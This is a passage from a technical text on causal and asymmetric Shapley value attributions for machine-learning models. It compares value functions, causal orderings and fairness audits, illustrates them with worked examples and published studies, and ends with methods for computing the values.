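Four causal structures could have produced the data in the three-feature example. $X_1$ could cause $X_2$, or $X_2$ could cause $X_1$. Both could be noisy copies of a hidden coin, each matching it with probability 0.947, which makes them agree 90% of the time. Or they could influence each other. Heskes and colleagues compared these four structures for a linear model that ignores its first feature, and this example follows the same pattern. The table gives the credit for $X_1$.

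| Causal structure | On-manifold, uniform weights | On-manifold, distal weights | Interventional, uniform weights | Interventional, distal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ causes $X_2$ | 0.133 | 0.267 | 0.133 | 0.267 |
| $X_2$ causes $X_1$ | 0.133 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden common cause | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0 | 0 |
| Mutual influence | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.133 |

In the first row, $X_1$ affects the prediction through $X_2$, so we can read 0.267 as an indirect effect. With a hidden common cause, neither feature precedes the other, so the distal weights are uniform and the on-manifold function still gives $X_1$ 0.133. The interventional function gives $X_1$ 0 in every order because setting $X_1$ never changes the expected output. The output stays at 0.25 if we know nothing else and at 0.50 if we know $X_3$, and setting $X_1$ also has no effect if we know $X_2$.

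Always putting $X_2$ first can also give $X_1$ an attribution of 0 on the manifold, but only for some models. Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ have a hidden common cause, and one model outputs $x_1$ while another outputs $x_2$. In each model, the unused feature has no effect, but on the manifold it gets 0 only if it always comes after the other feature. This requires $X_1$ to come first for the first model and $X_2$ to come first for the second. No fixed ordering weights can do both, so reordering alone can't separate causation from correlation.

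The weights that Frye and colleagues recommend have the same limit. In an appendix, they consider three causal graphs with two features. They put all the weight on the order 1, 2 for two of the graphs and weight both orders equally for the third. They use the on-manifold value function throughout, so the first two graphs lead to the same formulas. Their general rule weights both orders equally when neither feature is a known cause of the other. It therefore doesn't distinguish between independent features, features with a hidden common cause and features whose relation is unknown.

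### When the ordering is enough

The first two rows of the table agree in both distal columns, as they must when the precedence graph contains every causal relation among the features and there are no hidden common causes. Under these conditions, a permitted order adds a feature only after all of its causes. The known features then have no causes among the missing ones, so observing the known features has the same consequences as setting them. Heskes and colleagues prove that on-manifold and interventional attributions coincide in this case. Their proof also allows groups of features that influence each other.

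Ordering features causally can prevent mistakes. *Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2020) explains a mortality model's prediction for a 40-year-old, compared with a 35-year-old reference person. With on-manifold values and uniform weights, age received an attribution of −0.26, as if being older were protective. This happened because some orders put blood magnesium before age. The person's magnesium level suggested someone older than 40, so adding the true age lowered the predicted risk. With causes first, age received 0.16.

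The theorem also explains why replacing the on-manifold function with the interventional one made so little difference in the bike-rental example of Jullum and colleagues. They assumed a hidden common cause only for the two season features, so the two functions can differ only for the 2 of the 20 permitted sets that contain exactly one of these features. The season features are the sine and cosine of the time of year, which are almost uncorrelated over two full years, so even those two sets make little difference.

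Frye and colleagues want explanations to work with partial causal knowledge because a complete causal model is very rarely available in machine learning, where data sets often have hundreds or thousands of features. They add that a domain expert should check the causal relations first, because wrong ones would cancel the benefits.

Partial causal knowledge can be enough to interpret the total for a block of features. We can read $v(U)-v(\emptyset)$, the total for a first block $U$, as the effect of setting all of $U$, provided that nothing in the later block affects $U$ and no hidden cause affects both blocks. We don't need to know the causal relations inside each block for this, but we do need to know them to read a single feature's share as an effect.

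Even the total can be read causally only if no unrecorded factor influences features in both blocks, which is hard to check. The census data don't record parents' circumstances, which can influence both where a child is born (first block) and how long the child stays in school (second block). Some of the credit for native country could therefore reflect the parents' circumstances.

### Is the causal system the model or the world?

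Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, start from a different causal question. They distinguish a person's true features from the numbers that somebody enters into the program. The numbers cause the output, whatever causes what in the outside world. If we change one of these numbers, the others stay as they were, so the right way to fill in the missing ones is to draw them without regard to the known ones:

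$$\mathbb{E}\left[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\right]=\mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\right].$$

The right-hand side is the off-manifold value function. On this view, ordinary Shapley values are enough, and $X_1$ gets 0 in all four causal stories.

Janzing and colleagues object to the on-manifold function because it can credit a feature that the program does not use, such as body mass index in the mortality model. They count a change to the program's inputs as an intervention, which is why many authors call off-manifold values "interventional". Heskes and colleagues therefore called their values "causal". Sarpong and Commey advise anyone who reports Shapley values in a paper to state which value function they used.

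Frye and colleagues reply that they are explaining something else, because their method includes the causal structure of the data as well as that of the prediction process. Heskes and colleagues object that off-manifold values capture only direct effects, so a root cause such as a genetic marker may get no credit even when it causes everything else.

Heskes and colleagues include both kinds of effect by splitting each marginal contribution in two. The direct effect is the change in the expected output when we set the feature to its value but keep the distribution of the missing features the same. The indirect effect is the further change when we update that distribution to account for setting the feature. In the model $x_1+x_2$ with $X_1$ causing $X_2$, setting $X_1$ to 1 raises the expected output by 0.9. The direct effect is 0.5, and the indirect effect is 0.4 because $X_2$ becomes more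 likely to be 1.

| Value function and weights | $X_1$ | $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Off-manifold, any weights | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| On-manifold, uniform weights | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Interventional, uniform weights | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Interventional, $X_1$ first | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The first two rows agree for different reasons. Off the manifold, each feature gets credit only for its direct effect. On the manifold, each also gets credit for what it reveals about the other, and these amounts cancel. The interventional function gives $X_1$ credit for influencing $X_2$ but gives $X_2$ none for what it reveals about $X_1$, so even uniform weights favour the cause. Heskes and colleagues therefore say that one can include causal knowledge without asymmetric weights.

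They see the weights as an independent choice. Asymmetric weights may suit a clear sequence in time, since people mainly credit the root cause according to some psychological theories. Uniform weights are less sensitive to a wrong causal model. In the three-feature example, an unnecessary arrow from $X_1$ to $X_3$ lowers the credit for $X_1$ from 0.267 to 0.200 under distal weights. With the interventional function and uniform weights, the credit stays at 0.133 because $X_3$ doesn't respond to $X_1$ in the data.

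In the bike-rental data, Heskes and colleagues compared an October day and a December day, both about 13 degrees. The model predicted 6,117 rentals for the October day and 6,241 for the December day. Off-manifold values explained both predictions in nearly the same way, mostly by temperature, although 13 degrees is cool for October and warm for December. Asymmetric values gave most of the credit to the season, while interventional values with uniform weights split it between season and temperature. Heskes and colleagues consider this split the most natural explanation, but they didn't test that on users and acknowledge that such studies are still needed.

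These views conflict less when we consider how the answer will be used. A bank that wants to know whether its program uses a column should change only that column, as Janzing and colleagues recommend. A patient who wants to know how treating an underlying condition would change their predicted risk needs the interventional function, because it accounts for how the rest of the body would respond.

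### Combining orderings with interventions

The *shapr* package lets the analyst make the two choices separately. One setting restricts the calculation to orders that respect the blocks, and another specifies, for each block, whether its features are correlated because of hidden common causes or because they influence each other.

This last setting changes how *shapr* draws the missing features. It draws them block by block in causal order, always taking the earlier blocks into account. If the features in a block influence each other, it also takes into account the known features in that block. If they share hidden common causes, it ignores the known features in that block, since setting one feature wouldn't change the others.

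If all the features form a single block, the interventional function equals the off-manifold function when the features are dependent because of hidden common causes, and the on-manifold function when they influence each other. An analyst who uses the off-manifold or on-manifold function to measure causal effects is therefore making the corresponding causal assumption, perhaps without noticing.

The settings can represent hidden causes only within a block. If a hidden cause affects $X_1$ and $X_2$, the analyst has to put both in the same block, even when $X_1$ comes first in time. This would omit any real effect of $X_1$ on $X_2$. Fewer of the package's estimation methods support interventional values than asymmetric on-manifold values, because interventional values require *shapr* to generate missing features step by step.

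With hidden causes, the data may not be enough to compute an intervention's effect. A similar problem arises for do-Shapley values, which use the interventional function to explain the real outcome instead of the model's output. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) assumes a known causal graph in which the data determine the effect of setting every possible set of features. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) proves that the data only need to determine the effect of setting each feature by itself, which for ten features means 10 effects instead of 1,023.

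Another approach is to learn the graph from the data, as *Causal SHAP* (2025) does with the PC algorithm, a standard method. Correlations can show that two features are linked, but often not the direction of the link. In the three-feature example, all four causal stories produce the same data, so no algorithm could distinguish them without further assumptions.

### Giving credit to the links

Wang and colleagues think that one number per feature is not enough. They illustrate this with a model that predicts whether a pavement is slippery. The season affects rain and sprinkler use, which both make the pavement wet, but the model directly uses only the sprinkler and the wetness. Off-manifold values give the season no credit. Wang and colleagues argue that asymmetric values give it all the credit, because the season determines all the other features in their example. The interventional function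 with uniform weights divides the credit between causes and effects, so a feature can lose credit just because the analyst included its effects in the graph.

Shapley Flow instead gives credit to the arrows of the causal graph, including those that lead into the model. Every arrow initially transmits the value from a reference case. The method then switches the arrows to the values of the case being explained, following one path at a time from a root cause to the model's output. It credits each change in the output to every arrow on the path, then averages the credits over the possible orders of the paths.

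Suppose that $X_1$ causes $X_2$ in the three-feature example, and treat the chance event that makes $X_2$ differ from $X_1$ a tenth of the time as a separate cause of $X_2$. Averaged over random reference cases, the arrow from $X_1$ to $X_2$ gets 0.34 and the arrow from the chance event gets 0.04. The arrow from $X_2$ to the model gets their sum, 0.38, and the arrow from $X_3$ to the model gets 0.37. The two arrows into the model add up to the full 0.75. We can see that the model relies on $X_2$ and that most of the influence of $X_2$ comes from $X_1$, without having to divide the credit between them.

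Wang and colleagues tested the methods on linear models, where they could calculate the true effects. They measured both the direct effect of each feature and the full effect of changing it and letting the other features respond. Shapley Flow had no error, while asymmetric values had average errors of 1.5 and 0.6 on health data. But any method that gives each feature one number had to fail this test, because a single number can't equal two different effects. Shapley Flow's more serious drawback is that it needs a complete causal graph. Wang and colleagues call their own graph of the health data an oversimplification, though they point out that other methods also rely on unstated causal assumptions.

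Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) also assign credit to arrows in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, but they criticise both asymmetric Shapley values and Shapley Flow. With asymmetric weights, a cause never enters after its effect, so it gets no credit for what it adds when the effect is already present. They write that Shapley Flow assumes that only root causes make a contribution of their own. This second criticism seems too strong, since Wang and colleagues added a separate source of chance variation to every feature in their health data, as the example above does for $X_2$.

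### When the outcome causes the features

In medicine, the outcome often causes the features, as when a disease causes symptoms. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, study a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Blood glucose depends on both the breakfast and the disease:

$$G=85+0.4\,C+40\,Y+\text{noise}.$$

Here $C$ is the amount of carbohydrate in the breakfast, and $Y$ is 1 for the 15% of patients with diabetes and 0 for the rest. Breakfast and diabetes are independent. But once we know the glucose reading, a large breakfast makes diabetes less likely, because it explains a high reading. With a reading of 135, the formula implies a 91% probability of diabetes after 50 grams of carbohydrate and only 7% after 80 grams. Ordinary Shapley values therefore make a large breakfast look protective. This is collider bias, which can arise whenever we condition on a common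 effect of two variables.

The interventional function doesn't help if we explain the model's output, because both features are causes of that output even though neither causes diabetes. Martin and Haufe found that it still gave breakfast a misleading negative association. Their own method explains the outcome, and it sets the features we already know but only observes the new one:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}q(S)\left(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid x_i,do(x_S)]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(x_S)]\right),$$

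where $q(S)$ are the usual Shapley weights. If we set the glucose level ourselves, it no longer tells us anything about the disease or the breakfast, so breakfast gets 0.

Asymmetric values avoid the problem too. The only causal order of the two features puts breakfast before glucose. Breakfast alone does not help predict diabetes, so it gets 0. Martin and Haufe use a modified version that explains the outcome instead of the model's output, but for a perfect model the two are the same on the manifold. For the patient with a reading of 135 and a breakfast of 50 grams, the attributions are as follows.

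| Method | Breakfast | Glucose | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-manifold, uniform weights | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| On-manifold, breakfast first | 0 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| cc-Shapley | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The probability of diabetes rises from 0.15 to 0.91, but cc-Shapley accounts for only 0.49 of that 0.76 increase. It does not satisfy efficiency because it treats the new feature differently from the known ones, so its values don't come from a single value function $v(S)$. In this example, the asymmetric values remove the misleading credit and still add up to 0.76.

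Martin and Haufe object to how asymmetric values treat causal chains. If a feature $X$ affects the outcome only through a second feature $M$, $X$ comes first and gets the full change in the expected outcome from knowing $X$, $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X]-\mathbb{E}[Y]$. If the causation runs the other way, an infection (the outcome) might cause inflammation ($M$), which causes a fever ($X$). Inflammation then has to come before fever, and fever gets 0 if it adds no information once inflammation is known. cc-Shapley gives $X$ half of $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X]-\mathbb{E}[Y]$ in both cases.

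Whether the zero is a fault depends on the question. A doctor who has already measured the inflammation learns nothing more from the thermometer, so an asymmetric value of zero is right in that case. But a parent at home has only the thermometer, and a fever is good evidence of an infection.

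## When do asymmetric attributions mislead?

An asymmetric attribution can mislead even if the causal order is right, there are no hidden causes and the model is perfect. Domokos Kelen and three colleagues analyse how in *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis*. Their main application is mobile networks, where a base station's configuration affects its load and interference, which in turn affect users' download speeds. When downloads are slow, engineers want the explanation to point to the root cause, so putting causes first in the order seems natural.

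### Explained variance as a test

When a model predicts a number, we can't measure a feature's overall importance by averaging its local attributions, because the average is always zero. The expected output, averaged over the whole data set, is the same whichever features we know, so learning another feature doesn't change it. Ordinary Shapley values also average to zero.

Kelen and colleagues instead measure how much each feature reduces the squared error. Let $T$ be the outcome, and suppose we always make the best prediction from the features we know. The features in $S$ then explain this much of the outcome's variance:

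$$v(S)=\mathrm{Var}\left(\mathbb{E}[T\mid X_S]\right).$$

The second of two features to enter gets the pair's whole dividend, $d(\{1,2\})$, so entering first increases a feature's attribution only if this dividend is negative.

The test also applies to the global attributions that Frye and colleagues use for classifiers. If a two-class model gives the true probability $p$ of one class, a label sampled from its prediction is correct with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$. Averaging this over the data gives an accuracy gain of $2v(S)$ from the features in $S$.

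### When coming first costs credit

Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the outcome is

$$T=(2X_1+2X_2)^2=4X_1^2+8X_1X_2+4X_2^2.$$

The three terms are uncorrelated and have variances of 32, 64 and 32, for a total of 128. If we know only $X_1$, the best prediction is $4X_1^2+4$, which explains 32. Adding $X_2$ explains the other 96. The second feature therefore gets three times as much credit as the first, although the formula is symmetric in the two. Ordinary Shapley values give each feature 64, which avoids the false ranking but doesn't show that half of the variance comes from the two features jointly.

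If the outcome is $X_1X_2$, the imbalance is complete. Knowing only $X_1$, we always predict 0, so the second feature gets all the credit.

Neither feature causes the other in these examples, so an analyst would have no causal reason to order them. Kelen and colleagues therefore add a causal example, with $X_2=X_1+2Y$ and $T=(X_1+X_2)^2$, where $Y$ is independent noise with variance 1. The root cause $X_1$ again gets 32 and $X_2$ gets 96. But $X_1 $ would get only 24.3 if it came second, so putting it first raises its share. $X_2$ gets a large share mainly because it also carries the information in $Y$.

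The failure is clearer when the causal link is weaker. Suppose half of all base stations have a misaligned antenna. Misalignment raises the chance of heavy load from 40% to 60%, and downloads are slow only at stations with both problems.

| Weights | Misalignment | Heavy load |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment first | 0.090 | 0.120 |
| Equal weights | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Heavy load first | 0.120 | 0.090 |

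Misalignment is the root cause, yet it gets the least credit when it comes first. Its value of 0.090 correctly measures how much of the variance we can predict from misalignment alone, but it is a poor guide to what to repair, because realigning the antennas would end all the slow downloads.

### Why additive models help

In each of these cases, the second feature gains from an interaction. Kelen and colleagues propose using generalized additive models to remove interactions, which they do by fitting, for every set $S$, the best model that predicts the outcome by summing functions that each take one feature in $S$. They count only the variance this model explains.

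For $(2X_1+2X_2)^2$, the best additive model drops the term $8X_1X_2$. Each feature then explains 32 in either order, and the remaining 64 appears as a separate amount for interactions. They prove in their first theorem that this always works for independent features, meaning that what two features explain together equals the sum of what they explain separately.

The second theorem covers dependent features. If $F_1(X_1)+F_2(X_2)$ is the best additive prediction, then

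$$d_{\text{add}}(\{1,2\})\le-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(F_1,F_2).$$

To prove this, we start from the variance that a prediction $A$ explains, which is $2\,\mathrm{Cov}(T,A)-\mathrm{Var}(A)$. Substituting $F_1+F_2$ for $A$ gives what $F_1$ explains, plus what $F_2$ explains, minus $2\,\mathrm{Cov}(F_1,F_2)$. Neither function can explain more than the best prediction from its own feature, which gives the inequality. So if the two parts of the prediction tend to rise and fall together, a feature gets at least as much credit when it comes first as when it comes second. The theorem also holds for two groups of features.

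There is no such guarantee if the covariance is negative. Kelen and colleagues give an example, which they call unnatural, with two measurements, $0.1A+B$ and $0.1A-B$, where $A$ is the outcome and $B$ is noise with the same variance. Each measurement alone explains about 1% of the variance in $A$, but adding them cancels the noise, so together they explain all of it.

*Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) describes a more ordinary case. Homework adds 4 points to a student's exam result and a review session adds 2, but students who do their homework tend to skip the session. Students who attend score no better on average than those who don't, so attendance alone explains nothing. Homework alone explains 2.25, and the two together explain 3. Homework therefore gets 2.25 if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, even though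 the two effects on the exam result simply add up.

The same pattern occurs in real data. In a data set of 6,496 wines, König and colleagues found that residual sugar and density rise together but have opposite effects on quality, so we can see the effect of either one only when we know both.

Training a single additive model can still leave credit unevenly split between features that contribute equally. Suppose two independent fair coins determine a third feature, $X_3$, which is 1 when they differ, and an additive model outputs $x_3$. Under the on-manifold value function, the coin that comes first in the order gets no credit and the other gets all of it, because $X_3$ is known only once both coins are known. Refitting an additive model for every set of features removes this imbalance, but then neither coin gets any credit, although the coins are the only causes of $X_3$.

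Classifiers need extra care because their predicted probabilities are rarely sums of separate feature effects. Kelen and colleagues recommend explaining the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which many classifiers calculate as a sum. This remedy doesn't apply to attributions of accuracy, like those in the census experiment.

### How common are harmful interactions?

Kelen and colleagues looked for positive dividends in data on violent crime in 2,215 American communities. One notable pair of features was the share of residents aged 12 to 29 and the share of men who had never married, which had a correlation of 0.79.

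| Variance explained | Unrestricted models | Additive models |
|---|---|---|
| Age share alone | 7.58% | 7.58% |
| Never-married share alone | 9.22% | 9.22% |
| Both | 22.70% | 10.83% |

With unrestricted models, the never-married share gets 15.1% if it comes second, much more than it explains alone, even though we might expect two such similar features to be mostly redundant. With additive models, it gets 3.3%.

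A large portion of the 7,626 feature pairs in the crime data had positive dividends, but most of these disappeared when additive models were used. Kelen and colleagues attributed the rest to the small sample. In a larger data set on air pollution, some positive dividends remained because a few one-feature models were poorly trained.

Additive models can predict much less accurately, however. The next table gives the share of variance that each kind of model left unexplained.

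| Data | Additive | Unrestricted |
|---|---|---|
| Crime | 40.6% | 38.0% |
| Air pollution | 83.3% | 62.5% |
| Superconductors | 17.8% | 9.8% |
| Garment workers' productivity | 61.5% | 55.3% |
| Mobile network (ten groups of features) | 47.2% | 44.2% |

A compromise is to allow interactions only within groups of related features. With 13 such groups, the crime model left 38.6% unexplained, only slightly more than the unrestricted model.

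In the mobile network data, switching to additive models changed most groups' attributions only slightly. But the attribution for the network dimensioning group fell from 1.59 to 0.84, so the choice of model can matter a lot for a small contributor.

Checking pairs of features can miss interactions among three or more. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) analyses an outcome that is 1 when an odd number of three coins show heads. No single coin or pair of coins helps predict the outcome, so every pair has a dividend of zero, but the coin that comes last in the ordering gets all the credit.

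Even for two features, a dividend of zero doesn't rule out an interaction. König and colleagues give an example in which each feature explains exactly half of the variance in either order, because an interaction worth 26% of the variance cancels an equally large effect of dependence. They separate the interaction from the dependence by comparing the best additive model with the best unrestricted model. *Assessing high-order effects in feature importance via predictability decomposition* (2024) argues that their dependence term still mixes redundancy with synergy. In the homework example, for instance, the dependence makes the features more informative together.

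### Can a proxy hide discrimination?

In the admissions experiment, Frye and colleagues placed gender after department because they treated department as a "resolving" variable. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) defines a resolving variable as one that the sensitive attribute (here gender) influences in a way we accept as non-discriminatory.

Suppose a lender approves 70% of men and 30% of women, regardless of anything else, and a model reproduces these rates. An auditor treats occupation as a resolving variable. Among the applicants, 99% of men are drivers and 99% of women are clerks.

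If sex comes first, its global attribution is 0.08. If occupation comes first, sex gets only

$$2\times0.4^2\times0.99\times0.01\approx0.003.$$

This attribution is less than the 0.0045 we calculated for an 11-point gap in the admissions experiment, even though the gap here is 40 points within each occupation. Occupation receives nearly all the credit because it almost always reveals the applicant's sex. With equal weights, the attribution to sex would be 0.042, so the ordering causes most of the concealment.

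The local attributions reveal more, since a male driver's sex adds 0.004 to his predicted chance of approval, while a female driver's sex lowers hers by 0.396. An auditor should therefore look closely at the few people for whom the proxy is wrong. A sample of 10,000 applicants, half of them women, would include about 50 female drivers and 50 male clerks.

The attribution of 0.003 is defensible as an answer to the auditor's question, because learning the applicant's sex improves the predictions very little on average once we know the occupation. If the lender had based its decisions on occupation alone, and occupation were an acceptable reason, a value near zero would be correct.

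But this lender uses sex directly. Unresolved discrimination depends on the paths through which sex influences the decision, and a direct path counts as discrimination however closely occupation tracks sex. The attribution measures only the information that sex adds. It can't reliably distinguish the two lenders, since their models agree for most applicants.

Ordinary Shapley values have related problems with proxies. *Explainability for fair machine learning* (2020) describes a model retrained to suppress the influence of sex. The fairness attribution for sex fell to zero, but the attributions for marital status and household relationship rose. The method's attributions add up to the difference in average predictions between the groups, so shifting influence to a proxy doesn't reduce the total.

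### When local attributions cancel out

A global attribution can also be zero even when the model treats men and women very differently. Suppose that half of men and half of women repay their loans, whatever their income, and that income is unrelated to sex. A model gives every man a 70% chance of repaying and every woman a 30% chance. The auditor puts income first, which leaves the expected output at 50%. The table gives the local attribution of sex for each applicant's true class.

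| Applicant | Repays | Defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Man | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Woman | −0.2 | +0.2 |

Each cell contains a quarter of the applicants, so the global attribution of sex is exactly zero. The global attribution divides the model's accuracy among the features, and using sex makes the model no more accurate. This didn't happen in the admissions experiment because the recorded decisions were biased, so a model became more accurate by learning the bias.

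Ordinary Shapley values also give zero here, so asymmetry isn't the cause. An auditor can fix the problem by explaining the variance of the model's output instead of the model's accuracy, as Kelen and colleagues do when they extend their analysis to classifiers. Sex then gets $0.2^2=0.04$, which is all of the output's variance.

### Who decides which influences are fair?

Choosing the resolving variables is a value judgement. Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026) found in *Shapley meets Rawls* that age, working hours and marital status generate gender unfairness in the census data. An auditor might accept working hours as a reason for a difference in predicted income but reject marital status. Moving either feature into the resolving set can lower the attribution of sex without changing the model.

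The auditor also has to decide where to put features that are neither sensitive nor resolving. Suppose sex affects work experience, and a hiring model uses only experience. The auditor considers education an acceptable influence on hiring, but not experience. Frye and colleagues require education to come before sex and leave experience free, which permits three orders. Sex comes before experience in only one of them. In the other two it gets no credit, because experience already determines the prediction. With equal weights, sex gets a third of the credit it would get in the order education, sex, experience. To count all the influence through experience as discrimination, the auditor has to put experience after sex.

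Removing unfair influence raises a similar difficulty. According to *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), a model that lacks access to the sensitive attribute generally can't correct for unresolved discrimination without also removing influence that passes through resolving variables.

### The harm from a wrong order

Frye and colleagues warn that a wrong order can cancel the method's benefits. It can also make attributions less accurate than using no causal knowledge at all. If $X_1$ causes $X_2$ in the three-feature example, the correct order gives $X_1$ an attribution of 0.267, equal weights, which use no causal knowledge, give it 0.133, and the reversed order gives it 0. The attributions add up to 0.75 in all three cases, so the total doesn't reveal the error. Using an additive model doesn't prevent the error either, because the order can still shift credit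 between redundant features.

*Causal Explanations for Performance in Radio Networks* (Kelen, Kersch and Benczúr, 2022) shows how much the order can matter in real data. The researchers explained download speeds using four groups of measurements, including the load on each cell and the users' distance from the base station. An unrecorded configuration affects both, so they calculated attributions for both orders and averaged them. Distance had an average absolute attribution of 1.34 when it came before load and 0.47 when it came after. Load's attribution changed less, from 4.48 before distance to 4.19 after it. An engineer who wrongly settled on one order would still have identified load as the more important group, but could have misjudged the importance of distance by a factor of almost three.

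A small difference between additive and unrestricted models doesn't show that the causal order is correct or that there are no confounders. If the outcome and the features are jointly normal, the best prediction is always additive, so the two kinds of model agree under every order, including the wrong ones. Kelen and colleagues take a modest difference in the later mobile network experiment as a sign that their order is correct and that there are no confounders.

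The cancer study has a similar problem. van de Wiel and colleagues found that the genes' local attributions varied more clearly with tumour stage when genes came first (p = 4.3 × 10⁻⁹) than with equal weights (p = 0.0014). They conclude that asymmetric values better capture how tumour stage mediates the genes' effect, though they warn against interpreting the attributions causally without further assumptions. But we would expect the same pattern even if the disease had changed the genes' activity, as with their survival test.

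## How are the values computed when there are many features?

Twelve features have 479,001,600 orders, and 20 have more than two quintillion. That is too many to go through one by one, so a practical method has to count, group or sample the orders instead. It also has to calculate $v(S)$ for the sets formed as features are added in these orders.

For a single order, we need only $n+1$ values of $v$ to compute the marginal contributions of all $n$ features. These are the values for the sets we get by adding the features one at a time, from the empty set to the full one. For the order 3, 1, 2 in the three-feature example, we need $v(\emptyset)=0.25$, $v(\{3\})=0.50$, $v(\{1,3\})=0.90$ and $v(N)=1$. In the brain recordings, all the weight is on one order of the 178 readings, so 179 values are enough.

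### Fewer sets to evaluate

Different orders pass through many of the same sets, so an exact calculation needs each $v(S)$ only once. Twelve features have 4,096 sets, and precedence rules some of them out. Take the two blocks that Frye and colleagues used for the census data, with four features in the first block and eight in the second. Until the first block is complete, an order passes only through subsets of that block, of which there are $2^4$. After that, it passes through sets that contain the whole first block and some part of the second, of which there are $2^8$. Both counts include the first block by itself, so the total is

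$$2^4+2^8-1=271.$$

By default, *shapr* runs the model 1,000 times to estimate each $v(S)$, so explaining a single prediction takes about 270,000 runs with the two blocks and 4.1 million without them.

Other precedence relations reduce the computation less. In the cancer study, the constraints leave 72 of the 128 feature sets to evaluate. Treating the activity levels of 500 genes as one feature reduced the computation more than the constraints did.

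### Counting the permitted orders

We also need the weight of each set. If all permitted orders have equal weight, this depends on how many permitted orders there are. For blocks, that number is a product of factorials, but for a general precedence graph, counting the orders is #P-hard.

The class #P contains problems that ask how many solutions exist, rather than whether one exists. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in that class. Solving one in polynomial time, where the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, would prove that P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. *Counting Linear Extensions Faster than $2^n$* (Oka, 2026) states that counting permitted orders is #P-hard even if the features form just two levels, with arrows only from the first level to the second.

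The standard method counts the permitted orders of small sets first, then uses those counts for larger sets. A permitted order must end with a feature that doesn't have to precede any other member of the set, so we remove each such feature in turn and add up the counts for the sets that remain. In the three-feature example with $X_1$ before $X_2$, $X_2$ can follow either of the two orders of $\{1,3\}$, and $X_3$ can follow the one permitted order of $\{1,2\}$, so the full set has three permitted orders.

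In the worst case, this takes about $2^n$ steps. With help from Claude Opus 5 and ChatGPT, Oka found an algorithm that needs only about $1.791^n$ steps, which answered a question open since 2013. For 50 features, this reduces the steps from about $10^{15}$ to about $5\times10^{12}$, ignoring slower-growing factors.

Counting the permitted orders is rarely the obstacle to computing exact attributions. The standard counting method visits the same sets for which we have to calculate $v$, and adding a few counts takes far less time than running a model.

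### When a causal order makes the problem easier

Some models and data have enough structure that we can compute the values without going through all the sets. In a Naive Bayes distribution, one root feature influences all the others, and the others are independent of each other once we know the root. A simple model of a disease and its symptoms has this form. Ordinary on-manifold Shapley values are #P-hard to compute for such data, even if the model uses only one feature.

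*Beyond Shapley* proves that asymmetric values can be much easier to compute. The theorem assumes that the arrows from the root also form the causal graph and that all permitted orders have equal weight. For any family of models, we can then compute the asymmetric values in polynomial time exactly when we can compute ordinary Shapley values in polynomial time for independent features. This is possible for decision trees, for example, but remains intractable for general neural networks.

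To prove this, we put the root in a first block of its own. The other features then get ordinary Shapley values with the root known, and they are independent given the root. The root's own attribution, $v(\{1\})-v(\emptyset)$, also requires only averages of the model over independent features. We compute $v(\emptyset)$ by taking one such average for each possible value of the root and combining them.

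Conversely, suppose all the features are independent. We can then treat any one of them as the root of a Naive Bayes distribution in which the root has no influence. If we use each feature as the root in turn and average the results, every order gets equal weight, which gives the ordinary Shapley values.

The proof would fail if the root came last in the order. The other features would then enter while the root's value was still unknown, so they would depend on each other.

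### Grouping orders in a tree

*Beyond Shapley* also gives an exact method for causal graphs that are rooted trees, in which every feature except the root has one direct cause. To calculate a feature's attribution, the method groups all the orders in which the same set of features comes before it. It then computes only one marginal contribution per group and weights it by the number of orders in the group.

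In the earlier example, age precedes education and marital status, and education precedes occupation. Age and education come before occupation in all three permitted orders, so only marital status can fall on either side of it. Marital status comes before occupation in two orders and after it in one, so the orders form two groups.

In general, a feature's causes always precede it and its effects never do, so the groups differ only in the unrelated branches of the tree. Let $g(y)$ be the number of ways in which the branch starting at feature $y$ can contribute to the preceding set. If $y$ has no effects, $g(y)=2$, because $y$ is either in the set or not. Otherwise,

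$$g(y)=1+\prod_{z}g(z),$$

where $z$ runs over the direct effects of $y$. The 1 stands for leaving out $y$ and therefore its whole branch. Multiplying $g$ over the separate unrelated branches gives the number of groups.

A tree with depth $h$ and $l$ leaves (features without effects) has at most $h^l+1$ groups per feature. The number of leaves is in the exponent, so *Beyond Shapley* is misleading when it concludes that the number of groups is small for shallow trees. A Naive Bayes graph with a root and 20 leaves is as shallow as a branching tree can be, but each leaf has $2^{19}=524{,}288$ groups. A single chain of 21 features has one group per feature. Grouping therefore works best for trees with few leaves.

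A version of the standard test network *Child* with some arrows removed has $7.41\times10^{11}$ permitted orders but only about 2,003 groups per feature on average. An ordinary desktop computer found all the groups in less than a second. The groups depend only on the graph, so an analyst can reuse them for every prediction and every model.

### Drawing orders at random

If there are too many sets or groups, we can draw permitted orders at random and average each feature's marginal contribution over them. In the *Child* experiment, 1,000 orders gave an average relative error of around 8%, with the largest errors for features whose true values were very small. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders, so reducing it to 1% would take about 64,000 orders.

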